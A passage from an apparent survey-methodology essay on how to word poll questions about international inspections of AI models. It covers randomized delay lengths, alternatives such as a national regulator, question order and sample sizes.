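| The cost | Would you support or oppose these inspections if they delayed each new model by [one month / six months / a year]? |
| The alternative | Which would you prefer: international inspections, the same inspections by your national regulator, both, neither, or don't know? |

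A question that names the possible bodies separates people who want the UN involved from those who want a small group of powerful states, and from those who only want countries' rules to match. Respondents tick every body they would accept before choosing a favourite, so their answers also show who has a second choice. For example, a diplomat who prefers the UN but would accept a joint agency might support either.

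Asking about each power separately shows where support drops. A negotiator would learn far more from results of 85% for reports, 70% for test results, 45% for inspections and 30% for halting a training run than from a single figure of 80% for "oversight" (all invented numbers). The separate results would also show which powers a first agreement might leave out.

The question about who the rules would bind has two versions, and each respondent sees one at random. The difference between the two groups' answers shows how much support depends on rivals accepting the same rules. This would be especially informative about company staff, many of whom may want restraint only if their competitors are restrained too. The team could add the words "including your own employer" when surveying staff.

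The question about delay works the same way, with the length of the delay chosen at random. If support is about the same for one month and for a year, respondents either care a lot about inspections or aren't reading carefully. If support drops sharply at six months, the team has learned roughly how long a delay people will accept. Loss of secrecy is another drawback, but it needs its own question, because someone who objected to a question combining both could be objecting to either.

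The last question shows whether people want inspections to be international or just want inspections. A respondent who supports everything in the first four rows but prefers a national regulator with the same powers supports strict regulation rather than an international agency. Generation Lab's 2023 poll did not offer professors the "both" option.

A conjoint experiment could vary all these details at once, but it needs a large sample. Five fixed questions would still work with 50 officials or 100 laboratory employees, although the results for the two questions with random versions would be rough. The team could also ask half the sample the original question before the new ones and the other half after them. If support for "international oversight" is lower among people who have just read about inspectors and delays, the difference would show how much of the usual support depends on people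 not having thought about these details.
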